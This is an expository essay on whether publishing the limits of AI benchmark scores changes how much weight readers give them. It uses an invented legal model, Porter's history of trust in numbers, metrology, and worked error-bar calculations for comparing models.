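# Stating the limits of AI evaluation metrics: does it change how much weight the results get?

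## The claim, and what is needed to judge it

AI developers use benchmarks to compare models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a number. Often that number is the share of questions the model gets right. Many developers publish a model card with each model, a short document that gives the intended uses, evaluation results and limitations. The makers of the most capable models publish much longer ones, which they call system cards. Some developers also write a limits statement beside a score, explaining what the score does not show or how far off it may be.

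In an invented example, a company releases a model called Heron for legal work. Its model card reports one result, a score of 90% on a benchmark of 500 multiple-choice questions about commercial leases. Below the score, the company adds a limits statement. It gives a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 93%, a range that allows for the luck of which questions were in the set. The company also states that all 500 questions concern leases under English law, that some may also be in Heron's training data, and that the score does not measure how well Heron reviews a whole lease.

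A lawyer who reads this card wants to know how well Heron would handle the leases on her own desk, but the score of 90 only describes its performance on 500 questions. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) compare benchmarks with psychological tests and use the formula M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports a wider inference I only together with some assumptions A. The lawyer's assumptions include that her leases resemble the 500 questions and that Heron had not seen the answers before. Such assumptions concern construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt an account in which validity belongs to the interpretation rather than the test, and the last step in arguing for an interpretation is to narrow it until it fits the evidence. In a limits statement, the developer writes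 down what this narrowing would require and leaves the reader to do it.

### What model cards were for

Model cards began as a response to failures discovered only after companies had deployed their models. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and others later showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. Buyers could have learned little of this from the documentation. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a one- or two-page record with nine sections, from basic details of the model to "Caveats and Recommendations". They wanted developers to break results down by group, give confidence intervals where possible, and list out-of-scope uses, like warning labels on food and toys. They intended the cards for a wide readership,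 from engineers choosing between models to policymakers and the people a model's errors would hurt.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two example cards, each with a statement of the evaluation's limits. According to the card for a smile detector, the evaluation did not capture race or skin type, which earlier work had linked to uneven error rates. The artificial test data for a toxic-comment classifier, according to its card, covered "only a small set of very specific comments" and was not comprehensive.

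Mitchell and colleagues mainly wanted to keep models out of unsuitable uses and to let people compare models on more than one headline figure, rather than to lower the standing of scores, so they asked developers to publish more numbers. They conceded that the quality of a model card depends on the integrity of the people who write it, and doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones. They left the question of how different readers interpret and use cards to future work.

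Official guidance still mostly leaves open whether stating a metric's limits changes how much weight its results get. In its 2026 guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union) asks evaluators to discuss the limits of a benchmark's construct validity, meaning how well it measures what it is meant to measure. But the guide puts the interpretation of results out of scope. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from the US standards agency NIST that closed in March 2026, describes consistent practices for valid and transparent evaluation as only beginning to emerge. Model cards have also stayed short. *Learning From the Best* (2026) puts the median for popular models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, at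 roughly 450 to 480 words.

### What it would mean for a limits statement to work

The claim is that disclosing an evaluation's limits reduces the unwarranted authority of its scores. *REAL ML* (Smith, Amershi and colleagues, 2022) comes close to stating it, though for machine learning research papers rather than model cards. It says that openness about limitations helps ensure that findings are interpreted appropriately and makes research claims more credible. These two benefits can conflict. A lawyer who finds Heron's maker honest because of its caveats may rely on the 90 more than she would have without them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes gathering evaluation reports into a common format with a score for completeness, raises a related worry. A high score means that the reporting is complete, but the proposal concedes that readers may take it to mean that the evaluation was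 thorough.

To tell whether authority has fallen, and whether it ought to have, one needs a measure of it. The weight of a score is how far it moves a reader's estimate away from what the reader would otherwise have thought:

weight = (final estimate − prior estimate) ÷ (score − prior estimate)

Suppose that before opening the card, the lawyer expects Heron to answer 60% of questions about her own leases correctly. After seeing the score of 90%, she raises her estimate to 84%. She has moved 24 of the 30 points toward the score, so she has given it a weight of 0.8.

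The weight the evidence justifies is separate from the weight she gives it. In the simplest case, there is an even chance that the 500 questions are a perfect guide to her leases, in which case she should expect 90, and an even chance that they are no guide at all, in which case she should stay at 60. Her best estimate is then 75, which is a weight of 0.5. In practice, resemblance comes in degrees, and she isn't told the probability. Unwarranted authority is the excess of the weight given over the weight justified, in this case 0.3. Calibration is how closely the two weights match.

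| What the lawyer does | Final estimate | Weight | Distance from 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the score alone | 84 | 0.8 | 9 too high |
| Reads the limits statement and discounts a little | 78 | 0.6 | 3 too high |
| Reads the limits statement and nearly dismisses the score | 63 | 0.1 | 12 too low |

The fall to 78 is an improvement, but the fall to 63 is an overcorrection that leaves her further from the justified estimate than she was before reading any caveats. So showing that readers trust a figure less after a warning doesn't show that the warning helped them. To judge that, one has to know both their original estimate and the justified one. The justified estimate is much harder to establish, because an experimenter can't get it by asking readers. It has to come from another source, such as later data on how well Heron did with real leases.

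The cleanest test would give randomly chosen readers the same model card, include the limits statement for only half of them, and compare the two groups' estimates of the model's performance. No published experiment appears to have done this for a benchmark score in a model card. The existing evidence comes from related settings, and most of it bears on only one part of the claim at a time, so it helps to consider the parts separately. A limits statement changes how much weight readers give a result only if all of the following hold.

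1. **Someone knows the limit.** Heron's maker cannot report that test questions leaked into the training data if nobody has looked.
2. **The developer discloses it.** Smith and colleagues found that machine learning researchers perceive a stigma around admitting limitations and fear that it will get their papers rejected. A company with a product to sell presumably has reasons of its own.
3. **The reader notices.** A caveat on page 140 of a system card may be accurate and have no effect on anyone.
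4. **The reader discounts by about the right amount.** This is the step from 84 towards 75, and it can fail in either direction.
5. **The decision changes where it should.** If the lawyer would buy Heron at any estimate above 80, then moving from 84 to 78 stops the purchase. If her threshold is 70, she buys either way. Her estimate has improved and her conduct is the same.
6. **The discount survives quotation.** Many people will meet the 90 in a news story or a sales deck and never open the card.

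A statement can be worded so that it meets the second condition but fails the fourth. Smith and colleagues borrow a distinction between three ways researchers write about limitations. Some confess the flaws and beg reviewers to forgive them, some mention a limitation only to dismiss it, and others reflect on how it affects the findings. The third way is the ideal and the least common. A company that writes "as with all benchmarks, results may vary" has disclosed something, but the lawyer cannot use that to arrive at 75 or any other number.

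A case from outside AI shows how limits that analysts have written down can be lost or obscured before they reach the public. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraqi weapons. The Butler Review, the official inquiry that followed, found that expressions of uncertainty in the original, non-public intelligence assessments were missing from the dossier or not clear enough in it, though it found no deliberate distortion. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) use the episode in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* to show why communicating uncertainty matters.

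The chance that all the conditions hold falls with each one added. If each condition held four times in five, given that the earlier ones did, the first five would all hold about a third of the time and all six about a quarter of the time. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why good evidence for one condition gives rather little support to the claim as a whole.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, two kinds of trust

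The limits statement on Heron's card mixes two kinds of uncertainty, which van der Bles and colleagues call direct and indirect. Direct uncertainty is about the number itself, and communicators often express it as a range. Indirect uncertainty is about the quality of the evidence behind the number, and usually takes the form of caveats. In their clearest example, a forensic expert at a criminal trial testifies that the chance of a random person matching a DNA sample is one in ten million. That figure expresses direct uncertainty, since it bears on how strongly the match points to the accused. Doubts about the size of the DNA database or about contamination in the laboratory are indirect, because they are reasons to be less sure of the "ten million".

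On Heron's card, the interval from 87 to 93 expresses direct uncertainty, while the remarks about English law and training data express indirect uncertainty. The distinction matters a good deal for how much to discount the score, because an interval of this kind covers only chance variation in sampling. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that the error from an unrepresentative sample can be harder to quantify and may well be larger. In the lawyer's case, the justified estimate of 75 lies far outside the interval. If she thinks the interval covers all the uncertainty, she will never go below 87, and the limits statement will have falsely reassured her. The caveats that should lower her estimate most have no numbers attached. Research on the effects of such caveats is also harder to find in one place, since van der Bles and colleagues confined their review of psychological effects to direct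 uncertainty and wrote that indirect uncertainty deserved separate treatment.

Many scientists and officials assume that admitting uncertainty makes them look incompetent and gives critics an opening. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has suggested that openness might instead build trust in authorities. Both could be right, because "trust" can mean trust in a number or trust in its source. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) measured the two separately in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They asked people how reliable and trustworthy they thought a figure was, and how trustworthy they thought the writers of the report were. A range around an estimate is a good reason to find the estimate less informative, but it is also a sign of candour, and so a possible reason to think better of whoever published it.

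The best honest outcome for Heron's maker is that readers rely less on the score of 90 but no less on the company. But readers' ratings of the score and the company don't measure how much weight they give the score. The lawyer could rate the score as less reliable and still settle on 84.

### "Humble technical practice"

The phrase "humble technical practice" suits the habit of publishing limits beside scores, but it is not the name of an established method. Van der Bles and colleagues use "humility" in a narrow technical sense. They list nine ways to express direct uncertainty, from a full probability distribution to an outright denial that any uncertainty exists. "Humility" is their label for the seventh, which is mentioning that one might be wrong without saying by how much. A good limits statement should be more informative than this.

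The phrase is probably related to two ideas, both more ambitious than a paragraph in a model card. One is the "critical technical practice" that Philip Agre argued for in the 1990s. Agre took a doctorate in AI at MIT in 1988 and later became a social scientist. He wanted researchers to keep building systems while examining the assumptions in their methods and vocabulary, and to treat a technical impasse as a possible sign of a confused idea. He worried that AI researchers gave parts of their programs labels such as "reason" and "goal" although the link to human reasoning was loose. A benchmark with "reasoning" in its title invites the same confusion. Agre aimed his remedy at the people who build the systems, and it would help mainly with the first step, knowing what the limits are.

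In *Technologies of Humility*, Jasanoff (2003) argued that governments had come to rely on "technologies of hubris" to manage risky technologies. These are predictive methods, such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis, whose technical polish gives the false impression that the analysis is complete as well as rigorous. She attributed their power to their claims of objectivity and their disciplined approach, and cited Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* for the history. Her "technologies of humility" are institutional habits for dealing with what nobody can predict or control. They centre on framing (what is a project for?), vulnerability (whom will it harm?), distribution (who stands to gain?) and learning (how could anyone find out?). She wanted citizens to help answer these questions, so a developer who chooses a benchmark and then lists its caveats alone would not meet her demand.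 She called her proposals untested. She was also wary of disclosure as a cure, writing that research had consistently shown that transparency may inflame a controversy, because the parties use what they learn to pick apart each other's positions.

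## Why numbers carry authority: Porter's account and what it implies for disclosure

To predict whether a statement of limits will reduce the authority of a benchmark score, we need some idea of where that authority comes from. The best-known account is *Trust in Numbers* (1995, reissued 2020), in which Theodore Porter, a historian of science at UCLA, asked why quantitative methods have such prestige in business, government and social research.

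In *The Greatest Number*, an interview with Adam Florin that began in 2017, Porter said that accountants, engineers and economists developed their methods to solve their own problems, which in his account were largely problems of trust. He thinks the usual explanation, that numbers worked in physics and everyone else copied the physicists, gets the history wrong, though he said these professions liked the dignity of resembling a science.

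### Distance, rules and distrust

Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, gave a short version of the argument. People who work closely together can rely on unwritten skills and understandings because they know one another and can see who is competent, but strangers can't. Porter calls quantification a "technology of distance", a kind of public knowledge suited to audiences far outside the group that produced it. *Why We Trust Numbers More Than People* (Christianity Today, 1997), a review of Porter's book by the geographer David Livingstone, gives the example of farm produce. In eighteenth-century Europe, regions kept their own bushels as a symbol of liberty, but trade further afield required a common measure, which took state power to impose.

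The second step is mechanical objectivity, Porter's term for credibility gained by following explicit rules that leave no room for personal judgement. It is needed because a person measuring in a common unit might still favour his friends. "Objective" here means impersonal and does not imply "true". Ideally, any two experts who apply the rules will get the same result. Porter's plainest example is income tax. A government could ask people to contribute their fair share, or appoint experts to tell each citizen what to pay. Porter allows that such experts might do a better job than the tax code, but citizens would soon suspect them of abusing their power. So the authorities write rules instead, and add more when tax accountants find loopholes.

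The third step concerns who adopts strict rules. Porter takes heavy reliance on calculation as a sign of weakness, though it looks like a sign of expert power. *Ted's Numbers*, a volume for Porter's retirement by Wise, Morgan and colleagues, calls this step "thoroughly counterintuitive". Officials and professions whose judgement outsiders accept can decide as they think best, while those under suspicion give up some of their discretion in order to be believed. Porter finds the same pattern in academic disciplines. Inferential statistics entered psychology largely through parapsychology, whose claims were so suspect that it needed any evidence of objectivity it could get, and educational psychology, where test scores helped principals assert themselves over teachers and calm suspicious parents. A 1974 manual of the American Psychological Association told researchers to treat a significance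 test like a tax return: "Take what's coming to you, but no more."

Porter allows for causes other than distrust. He writes that where there is money there are bound to be numbers, and that psychologists also had good scientific reasons for using statistics. He also thinks that rule-following is always a matter of degree, and that accountants make many quiet judgements while appearing to do routine sums.

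Porter's theory explains why people give numbers weight, but it doesn't determine how much weight a given number deserves. A rule that an agency adopted to placate a hostile committee may still measure the right thing. Suppose the lawyer in the earlier example gives Heron's score of 90% a weight of 0.8 mainly because she distrusts sales talk. Her reason for trusting the score would not show that 0.8 is too high.

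### The Army engineers

Porter's case from American government is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and improves waterways. In his chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, he writes that early in the twentieth century people usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone. The members of Congress who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and did not inquire too closely.

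A 1936 flood control act required the Corps to find that a project's benefits exceeded its costs before construction could be authorised. Funding for water projects grew substantially in the same period, which brought stronger opposition. Electricity companies argued that the Corps exaggerated the value of power from public dams by ignoring how demand varies over the day. Railroads attacked its estimates of canal traffic. At congressional hearings, these opponents made the Corps explain its sampling methods, freight forecasts and assumptions about interest rates.

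Rival agencies caused worse trouble. Both the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice was to depend on whether the dam would bring more benefit through irrigation or through flood control. The agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open fight lasted more than ten years. To prevent another one, officials moved towards uniform methods supervised by the Bureau of the Budget, and agencies recruited academic economists to apply them. Porter (2007), in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem of Distrust*, stresses that engineers were practising cost-benefit analysis before economists took it up.

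The hearings are the closest example in this history to the disclosure of a metric's limits, although the Corps disclosed its assumptions under pressure from opponents. The opponents won few of their battles, and the Corps mainly lost its freedom to calculate as it saw fit. Once everyone could see how much judgement went into cost-benefit ratios, officials wrote more detailed rules and went on relying on the ratios.

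The ratio also had legal force, so its authority did not depend on anyone believing it. A member of Congress could think a figure of 1.2 was nonsense and still need it to get a dam approved. In the book, Porter calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide" (quoted in Passi and Jackson, 2018, *Trust in Data Science*). *Opium in science and society* (Marewski and Bornmann, 2018) makes a similar point about academic hiring, where citation counts help a committee defend itself against accusations of arbitrary or nepotistic choices.

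This suggests that a limits statement can correct what readers think of a score without correcting how they use it. Suppose a law firm's purchasing committee has to justify its choice of software to the partners. After reading the caveats on Heron's card, every member might lower their private estimate from 84 to 75. They might buy Heron anyway, because a score of 90 is still the easiest reason to defend.

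### Actuaries, accountants and physicists

Many British life insurance companies in the 1840s were doubtful. The Encyclopedia of Actuarial Science's *History of Actuarial Profession* (2004) records that none of the 47 life insurers provisionally registered in 1845 still existed in 1887. Dickens put a fraudulent insurer into *Martin Chuzzlewit*. In 1853 a parliamentary committee took evidence on how the government might tell a sound company from an unsound one.

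Experienced actuaries from reputable companies, who calculated what insurers must charge and hold in reserve, told Parliament that no formula would be enough. According to Surfing Complexity's *Book review trust in numbers* (2024), which quotes Porter's chapter, they said that their methods could not deliver precision and that a sound company depended on judgement and discretion. Uniform rules of calculation might only produce "uniform errors". Charles Ansell had argued similarly before another committee a decade earlier, fearing that the post of government actuary would go to some brilliant mathematician fresh from university with no experience of the business. When the 1853 committee asked about the accuracy of companies' financial reports, Samuel Ingall replied that the best security was "the character of the parties giving them", and William Farr assured its members that "actuaries are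 gentlemen".

The actuaries largely got what they wanted. Booth (2011), in *‘Freedom with Publicity’*, describes the legal framework for life insurance from 1870 as generally liberal and widely supported, particularly by actuaries. He adds that the framework probably made it harder for new companies to enter the market.

American accountants made much the same argument in the 1920s and 1930s. Leaders of the profession said that figures alone were never informative enough and often misled, and that the public should rely on an accountant's interpretation. One of them, Walter Wilcox, warned in 1941 that costs "give a false impression of accuracy". The accountants largely failed to persuade regulators, who feared that investors would lose confidence in company accounts without standard rules. They had to set up their own standards board to keep the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates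 financial markets, from dictating everything to them.

In his review of the book, Rob Hagendijk asks why the British actuaries succeeded where the American accountants failed. Porter attributes the difference mostly to social position. He gives a similar explanation in his chapter on French state engineers, who also came under pressure to turn their judgement into rules but resisted because they belonged to an elite at the centre of the state.

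Porter's last chapter discusses high-energy physicists, who are among the most mathematical people. Jerome Ravetz, in *In Numbers We Trust* (1997), thought it the most important chapter for research scientists. When leading physicists decide which results to believe, they rely less on refereed publication and quantitative technique than one might think. They rely on detailed assessments of one another, while lower-status staff do much of the strictly disciplined technical work. This fits the rest of Porter's theory, since the leading physicists form a small community whose members know each other's work. It also suggests that a limits statement is least useful to the people best able to understand it, because they have already discounted the results themselves.

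### Who gains when a developer admits limits

The argument that disclosure weakens a score's authority rests on a remark Porter makes about economists. He writes that governments let economists work close to power because people assume they only apply rules, and that showing they have acted "arbitrarily or creatively" is a damning criticism. If numbers have authority because nobody appears to have exercised discretion, admitting discretion should reduce that authority.

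But caveats differ in how much discretion they reveal. Suppose Heron's maker writes that it tried four ways of wording the questions and reported the best result. The lawyer now knows that somebody made a choice, and the 90 looks more like the company's opinion. The statement that all the questions concern English law limits the scope of the score without suggesting that anyone departed from the rules. A confidence interval is calculated by a rule, so it could even make the card look more rigorous. On Porter's account, then, readers should react most strongly to admissions of choice and least to intervals.

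These reactions may not match how much each limit matters. The choice of wording might have raised Heron's score by only two points, while the restriction to English law might make the score nearly useless to a lawyer in Texas. If she reacted mainly to signs of discretion, she would discount the score more for the wording than for the restriction to English law. The total weight she gives the score might still fall by about the right amount, but only by luck.

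Disclosure might also shift authority from the score to experts without much changing the total. A caveat with no number attached needs interpretation. If the lawyer can't work out how far possible leaks into the training data should lower the 90, she will probably ask somebody who can, perhaps a consultant or one of Heron's own sales engineers. That person's judgement then largely replaces the score. Marewski and Bornmann want something like this in research evaluation, with evaluators who know the field, the metrics and statistics, and who use simple rules of thumb. The lawyer's conclusion would depend on whom she asks. An independent consultant who has watched similar products fail on real leases might bring her down to 75, while a sales engineer might talk her back up to 84.

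The Victorian actuaries are only a partial case of this. They stressed the imprecision of their methods and concluded that people should trust their judgement, but they already had the authority they were defending, so their testimony did not shift it from the numbers to them. They were also testifying to a committee that was considering a rule they disliked, and they spoke about actuarial methods in general, so policyholders learned nothing about which company's accounts were shaky. Ravetz adds that one of their main arguments was that too much openness would alarm the public unnecessarily, and that they wanted regulation through private understandings. Their example shows that experts can use imprecision to defend their discretion while opposing disclosure.

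The American accountants weaken the case further, because they also said that the numbers misled, and saying so gained them no authority. Comparing the two professions suggests that admitting imprecision helps experts whom people already trust and does little for the rest. But the professions were in different countries, most of a century apart, so I would not put much weight on the comparison.

The American Academy of Actuaries' *Up To Code* now encourages actuaries to explain how far outcomes may vary, partly as a "defensive practice", since a client who got no caveats may blame the actuary when events don't match the projection. Porter describes the opposite incentive among auditors, who generally don't publish an opinion on a company's soundness with its accounts. Announcing that a client is nearly bankrupt is awkward, a favourable opinion that proves wrong invites lawsuits, and regulators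 prefer standard categories. An AI developer has reason to respond to both incentives. A general warning that benchmarks are imperfect protects the company, but the lawyer would get far more help from a specific judgement, such as "we would expect about 75% on ordinary commercial leases", which she could complain about later if it proved wrong.

### Admitting uncertainty and keeping authority

Climate scientists who advise governments face a similar problem, because they have to talk about uncertainty and still want officials to use their work. Shackley and Wynne (1996), in *Representing Uncertainty in Global Climate Change Science and Policy*, studied how these scientists manage it. Shackley and Wynne accept that uncertainty tends to challenge the authority of climate science, especially when policymakers use the science, but argue that more uncertainty does not always mean less authority,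 because much depends on how scientists talk about it.

Shackley and Wynne use the term "boundary-ordering devices" for ways of talking that reconcile uncertainty with scientific authority. These devices work when people on both sides of the boundary between science and policy accept the same general statement but understand it differently in detail. An invented example from AI is "this benchmark gives an indication of legal ability". An engineer might take this to mean that the score can rank models but is weak evidence of how they would perform in legal practice. A buyer might take it to mean that the score is roughly right. Both can accept the sentence without the buyer changing her estimate of the model's ability.

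In a later paper, *Global Warming Potentials* (1997), Shackley and Wynne argue that vagueness can even help keep a number in use. Global warming potentials are an index for comparing the warming effects of different greenhouse gases. They contend that ambiguity about what the index means is a major reason why scientists developed it and why it has lasted as a policy tool.

This work makes it hard to treat authority that survives disclosure as good or bad in itself. Officials who still rely on a climate model after hearing about its uncertainties may be right to do so, if it is still the best guide they have, or they may not have understood the warning. Either could be true of readers who remain confident in a developer after it admits the limits of its evaluations.

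Ravetz is more optimistic about candour. He wrote that people in environmental risk assessment argued openly about the numbers, and that nobody doubted that values and assumptions influenced them. He thought the field flourished anyway, and that admitting its weaknesses had made it stronger. If he was right, disclosure would be in a developer's own interest. But he made the point in passing and offered no evidence. Jasanoff, by contrast, warned that transparency can inflame a controversy.

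Even if Ravetz was right, a stronger field does not necessarily mean better-calibrated readers. The experiments on candour discussed later measure some of readers' reactions directly.

### How well the account fits AI benchmarks

A benchmark has much of what Porter describes. Heron's maker wants to sell Heron, so the lawyer has little reason to accept its opinion that the model is good at legal work. A score on a fixed set of questions, marked by a fixed rule, seems not to depend on that opinion. She can also compare it with other models' scores without knowing anyone at the companies that built them. In school testing, probably the closest of Porter's examples, standard measures gave outsiders power at the expense of the teachers who knew the pupils. Benchmarks may likewise give buyers some protection against developers, and buyers would lose part of it if caveats made them rely on developers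 to interpret the scores.

Porter's account fits AI evaluation less well on the question of who makes the rules. Congress, the courts and federal regulators could force American engineers and accountants to use standard methods. An AI developer often chooses which benchmarks to report and how to run them, even if the scoring is mechanical. General Electric, which Porter discussed in his interview with Florin, is a closer parallel than the Corps. It reported impressive earnings year after year, partly because its accountants moved money between categories to beat the expectations of analysts and shareholders. It eventually had to correct its earnings and pay a $50 million fine. Porter calls opportunities to shift money this way "spaces of exploitable ambiguity". He also warned that a decent but imperfect indicator will often perform terribly once people gain by conforming to it.

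Competitors are another complication. The railroads and electricity companies had the knowledge and motive to expose the Corps's assumptions, and rival AI developers have both too. But a rival that advertises its own score on a benchmark benefits from the benchmark's reputation, so it has more reason to criticize how Heron's maker ran the test than to question whether the test measures legal ability.

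Buyers are often less distant than Porter's publics. The lawyer can try Heron on ten old leases whose problems she already knows, whereas a citizen in 1940 had no comparable way to check the Corps's arithmetic. Ten leases are a small sample, but they are the kind she handles. She may learn more from this trial than from any limits statement, and the score may matter only in getting Heron onto her shortlist. Porter's account applies better to readers who cannot run such a trial, including many officials, investors and members of the public.

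A metric can have even less authority inside a company. Passi and Jackson's study draws on six months of fieldwork at a large American e-commerce and media company, where Passi worked as a data scientist. They found that evaluating a model rarely meant just applying set criteria. Data scientists tried to reproduce results, and experts with different priorities negotiated over whether a model was good enough. This resembles how the physicists settled what to believe, among colleagues who could question one another. The company was using models in its own businesses rather than publishing scores for outsiders, so the study offers little evidence about how outside readers treat a benchmark.

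Porter's history supports the view that numbers can gain authority because they seem to remove personal judgement, and can keep it even when the people using them know that plenty of judgement remains. He did not test whether voluntarily stating a number's limits corrects this. None of the cases above compares people who saw a figure alone with people who saw the same figure with its limits, and none provides an independent estimate of how much weight the figure deserved. The Corps's experience gives some reason to doubt that exposing assumptions is enough, at least where an institution requires a number before it can act. For a reader like the lawyer, who is free to change her mind, the effect of stating limits depends first on whether they are the ones that matter for her leases.

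## What can be wrong with an evaluation score, and which limits can be stated

Heron's maker can state only the limits it knows about, and can put figures on only some of those. Metrology, the science of measurement, has the most developed rules for stating and quantifying such limits. Its standard reference is the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM). According to its central part, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a measurement result is only an estimate and is "complete only when accompanied by a statement of the uncertainty". Without that statement, users can't tell how far to rely on the result or compare it properly with another.

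The rule is fairly recent. In 1977 the international committee that oversees metrology noted that laboratories had no agreed way of expressing uncertainty. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures then questioned 32 national laboratories, and 21 replied. Almost all of those wanted a common procedure, but they disagreed about what it should be. The resulting method lets an evaluator calculate an uncertainty from repeated observations or estimate it from other knowledge, such as experience or reference data. Either way, the evaluator expresses it as a standard deviation, so that anyone can combine the uncertainties into one.

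The evaluator also has to say which quantity the result describes. JCGM gives the example of a steel bar about a metre long. Someone who wants its length to the nearest millimetre doesn't need to mention the temperature, but someone who wants it to the nearest micrometre has to specify the temperature and pressure, because without them the bar has no single length at that precision.

### Readings and results

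In the terms of recent philosophy of measurement, a benchmark score is closer to an instrument reading than to a measurement result. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, separates an instrument's indications, such as the position of a pointer or the marks on a multiple-choice questionnaire, from the outcome of a measurement, which is a claim about the object. Inferring the outcome from the indications requires a model of the measuring process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of measuring rods, which change length with temperature. Someone who corrects for this and someone who ignores it will report different lengths from the same reading.

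Heron's score is 450 answers marked correct out of 500, which could be used to support at least three claims. The narrowest is that Heron answered 450 of these questions correctly, which requires only that the answer key is right. A broader claim is that Heron would answer between 87% and 93% of similar questions correctly, which also requires that the 500 questions resemble a random sample of all similar ones. The broadest is that Heron is good at lease law, which requires much more. If a model card prints "90%" under the heading "legal reasoning", the reader can't tell which claim the company is making.

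Tal summarises the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's account, in which measuring means locating an object in a space of possible states that a theory provides. The outcome is a region of that space, not necessarily a number. The share of similar questions that Heron would get right must lie between 0% and 100%, and the interval from 87% to 93% is a region within that range. Nobody has a comparable theory of the possible states of legal ability, so it is unclear what region of those states a score of 90% would correspond to.

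For a similar reason, the GUM fits benchmarks only in part. Its newer introduction, JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), counts some computational processes as measurements and allows the measured object to be virtual, so tests of software could qualify. But it describes measurement as comparison with a standard, and legal ability has no standard unit.

### A three-point lead

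Some of the uncertainty in a score is easy to calculate. Suppose the lawyer is also considering two cheaper models, Kestrel and Osprey, which scored 85% and 82% on the same 500 questions. She wants to know whether Kestrel's lead could be due to chance.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas. He treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions, and asks how far the score might differ from the score on that whole population. For answers marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score p on n questions is:

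standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

This gives a standard error of 1.6 points for Kestrel and 1.7 for Osprey. If each model had faced its own random sample, the standard error of the gap would be the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 2.35 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% interval, so the gap is 3 points, plus or minus 4.6. It could plausibly be anything from a 7.6-point lead for Kestrel to a 1.6-point lead for Osprey.

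But both models answered the same questions, and that information helps. Say both were right on 385 questions and both wrong on 50, while Kestrel alone was right on 40 and Osprey alone on 25. The luck of drawing an easy or a hard set affects both models alike and largely cancels out. Only the 65 questions on which they differed separate them. As a share of 500 that is 0.13, and the standard error of the gap becomes:

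√((0.13 − 0.03²) ÷ 499) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 points

The interval is now 3 points plus or minus about 3.2. It still includes zero, but only just.

To calculate the narrower interval, the lawyer needs to know which questions each model got right. If the two model cards report only 85% plus or minus 3.1 and 82% plus or minus 3.4, the narrowest interval she can calculate for the difference is plus or minus 4.6 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) similarly points out that one error bar per model on a leaderboard can't in general serve for every comparison between models. A developer would help readers compare models more by publishing the model's answer to each question than by printing an interval beside each score.

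The interval also depends on how the questions are related. If the benchmark has ten questions about each of 50 leases, a model that misreads one lease may get several questions wrong, so the 500 questions provide less information than 500 unrelated ones would. Miller found that allowing for this raised the standard error by a factor of 1.88 on MGSM, a mathematics benchmark that gives each problem in ten languages, and by a factor of about three on a reading test with many questions per passage. A factor of 1.88 would raise the lawyer's 3.2 to about 5.9.

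Scores also vary by chance because many models choose their words partly at random. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, a model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Developers can reduce this noise by averaging the model's scores over several answers to each question. In one of Miller's examples, two answers per question cut the variance by a third, but no number of repeats could cut it by more than two thirds, because the score still depends on which questions happen to be in the set.

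Developers may well report intervals that are too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If that were true of the 3.2, the correct figure would be between 5.3 and 8.

### Wording, wrong answers and leaks

All of these intervals are calculated as if the test were fixed. Language models are also sensitive to small changes in the phrasing of a question or instruction. Suppose that rewording the instructions shifts Kestrel's score with a standard deviation of 1.5 points and has no effect on Osprey's. If the wording was an arbitrary choice, its effect is another independent source of uncertainty, and the squares add as before. The standard error of the gap rises from 1.6 to 2.2 points, and the interval widens from 3.2 to about 4.3.

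If Kestrel's maker tried four wordings and reported the best score, that score would be biased upward as well as noisy. Picking the best of four would add about 1.5 points on average, which is half of Kestrel's lead. The lawyer would need to know about the selection, because a wider interval around 85% would not correct the bias.

Wrong answer keys are harder to summarise, because their effect depends on which questions they fall on. Suppose 3% of the keys are wrong, which is 15 questions and happens to equal the gap between the models. If both models gave the true answer to all 15, their scores should each be 3 points higher, at 88% and 85%, and Kestrel's lead is unchanged. In the worst case for Kestrel, only Kestrel was marked right on those 15 questions, and Osprey gave the true answer to each. Correcting the keys then swaps the two scores, and Osprey leads by 3 points. If instead only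 Osprey was marked right on all 15 and Kestrel gave the true answers, Kestrel's lead grows to 9 points.

Both extremes would be very unlikely if the errors were scattered at random, but leaked questions make the first less unlikely. A model that has memorised the published answers gets credit for repeating the wrong ones, while a model that works out the true answers to those questions loses marks. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) observes that an answer key also gets 100% on an exam, though nobody would credit it with knowing the subject.

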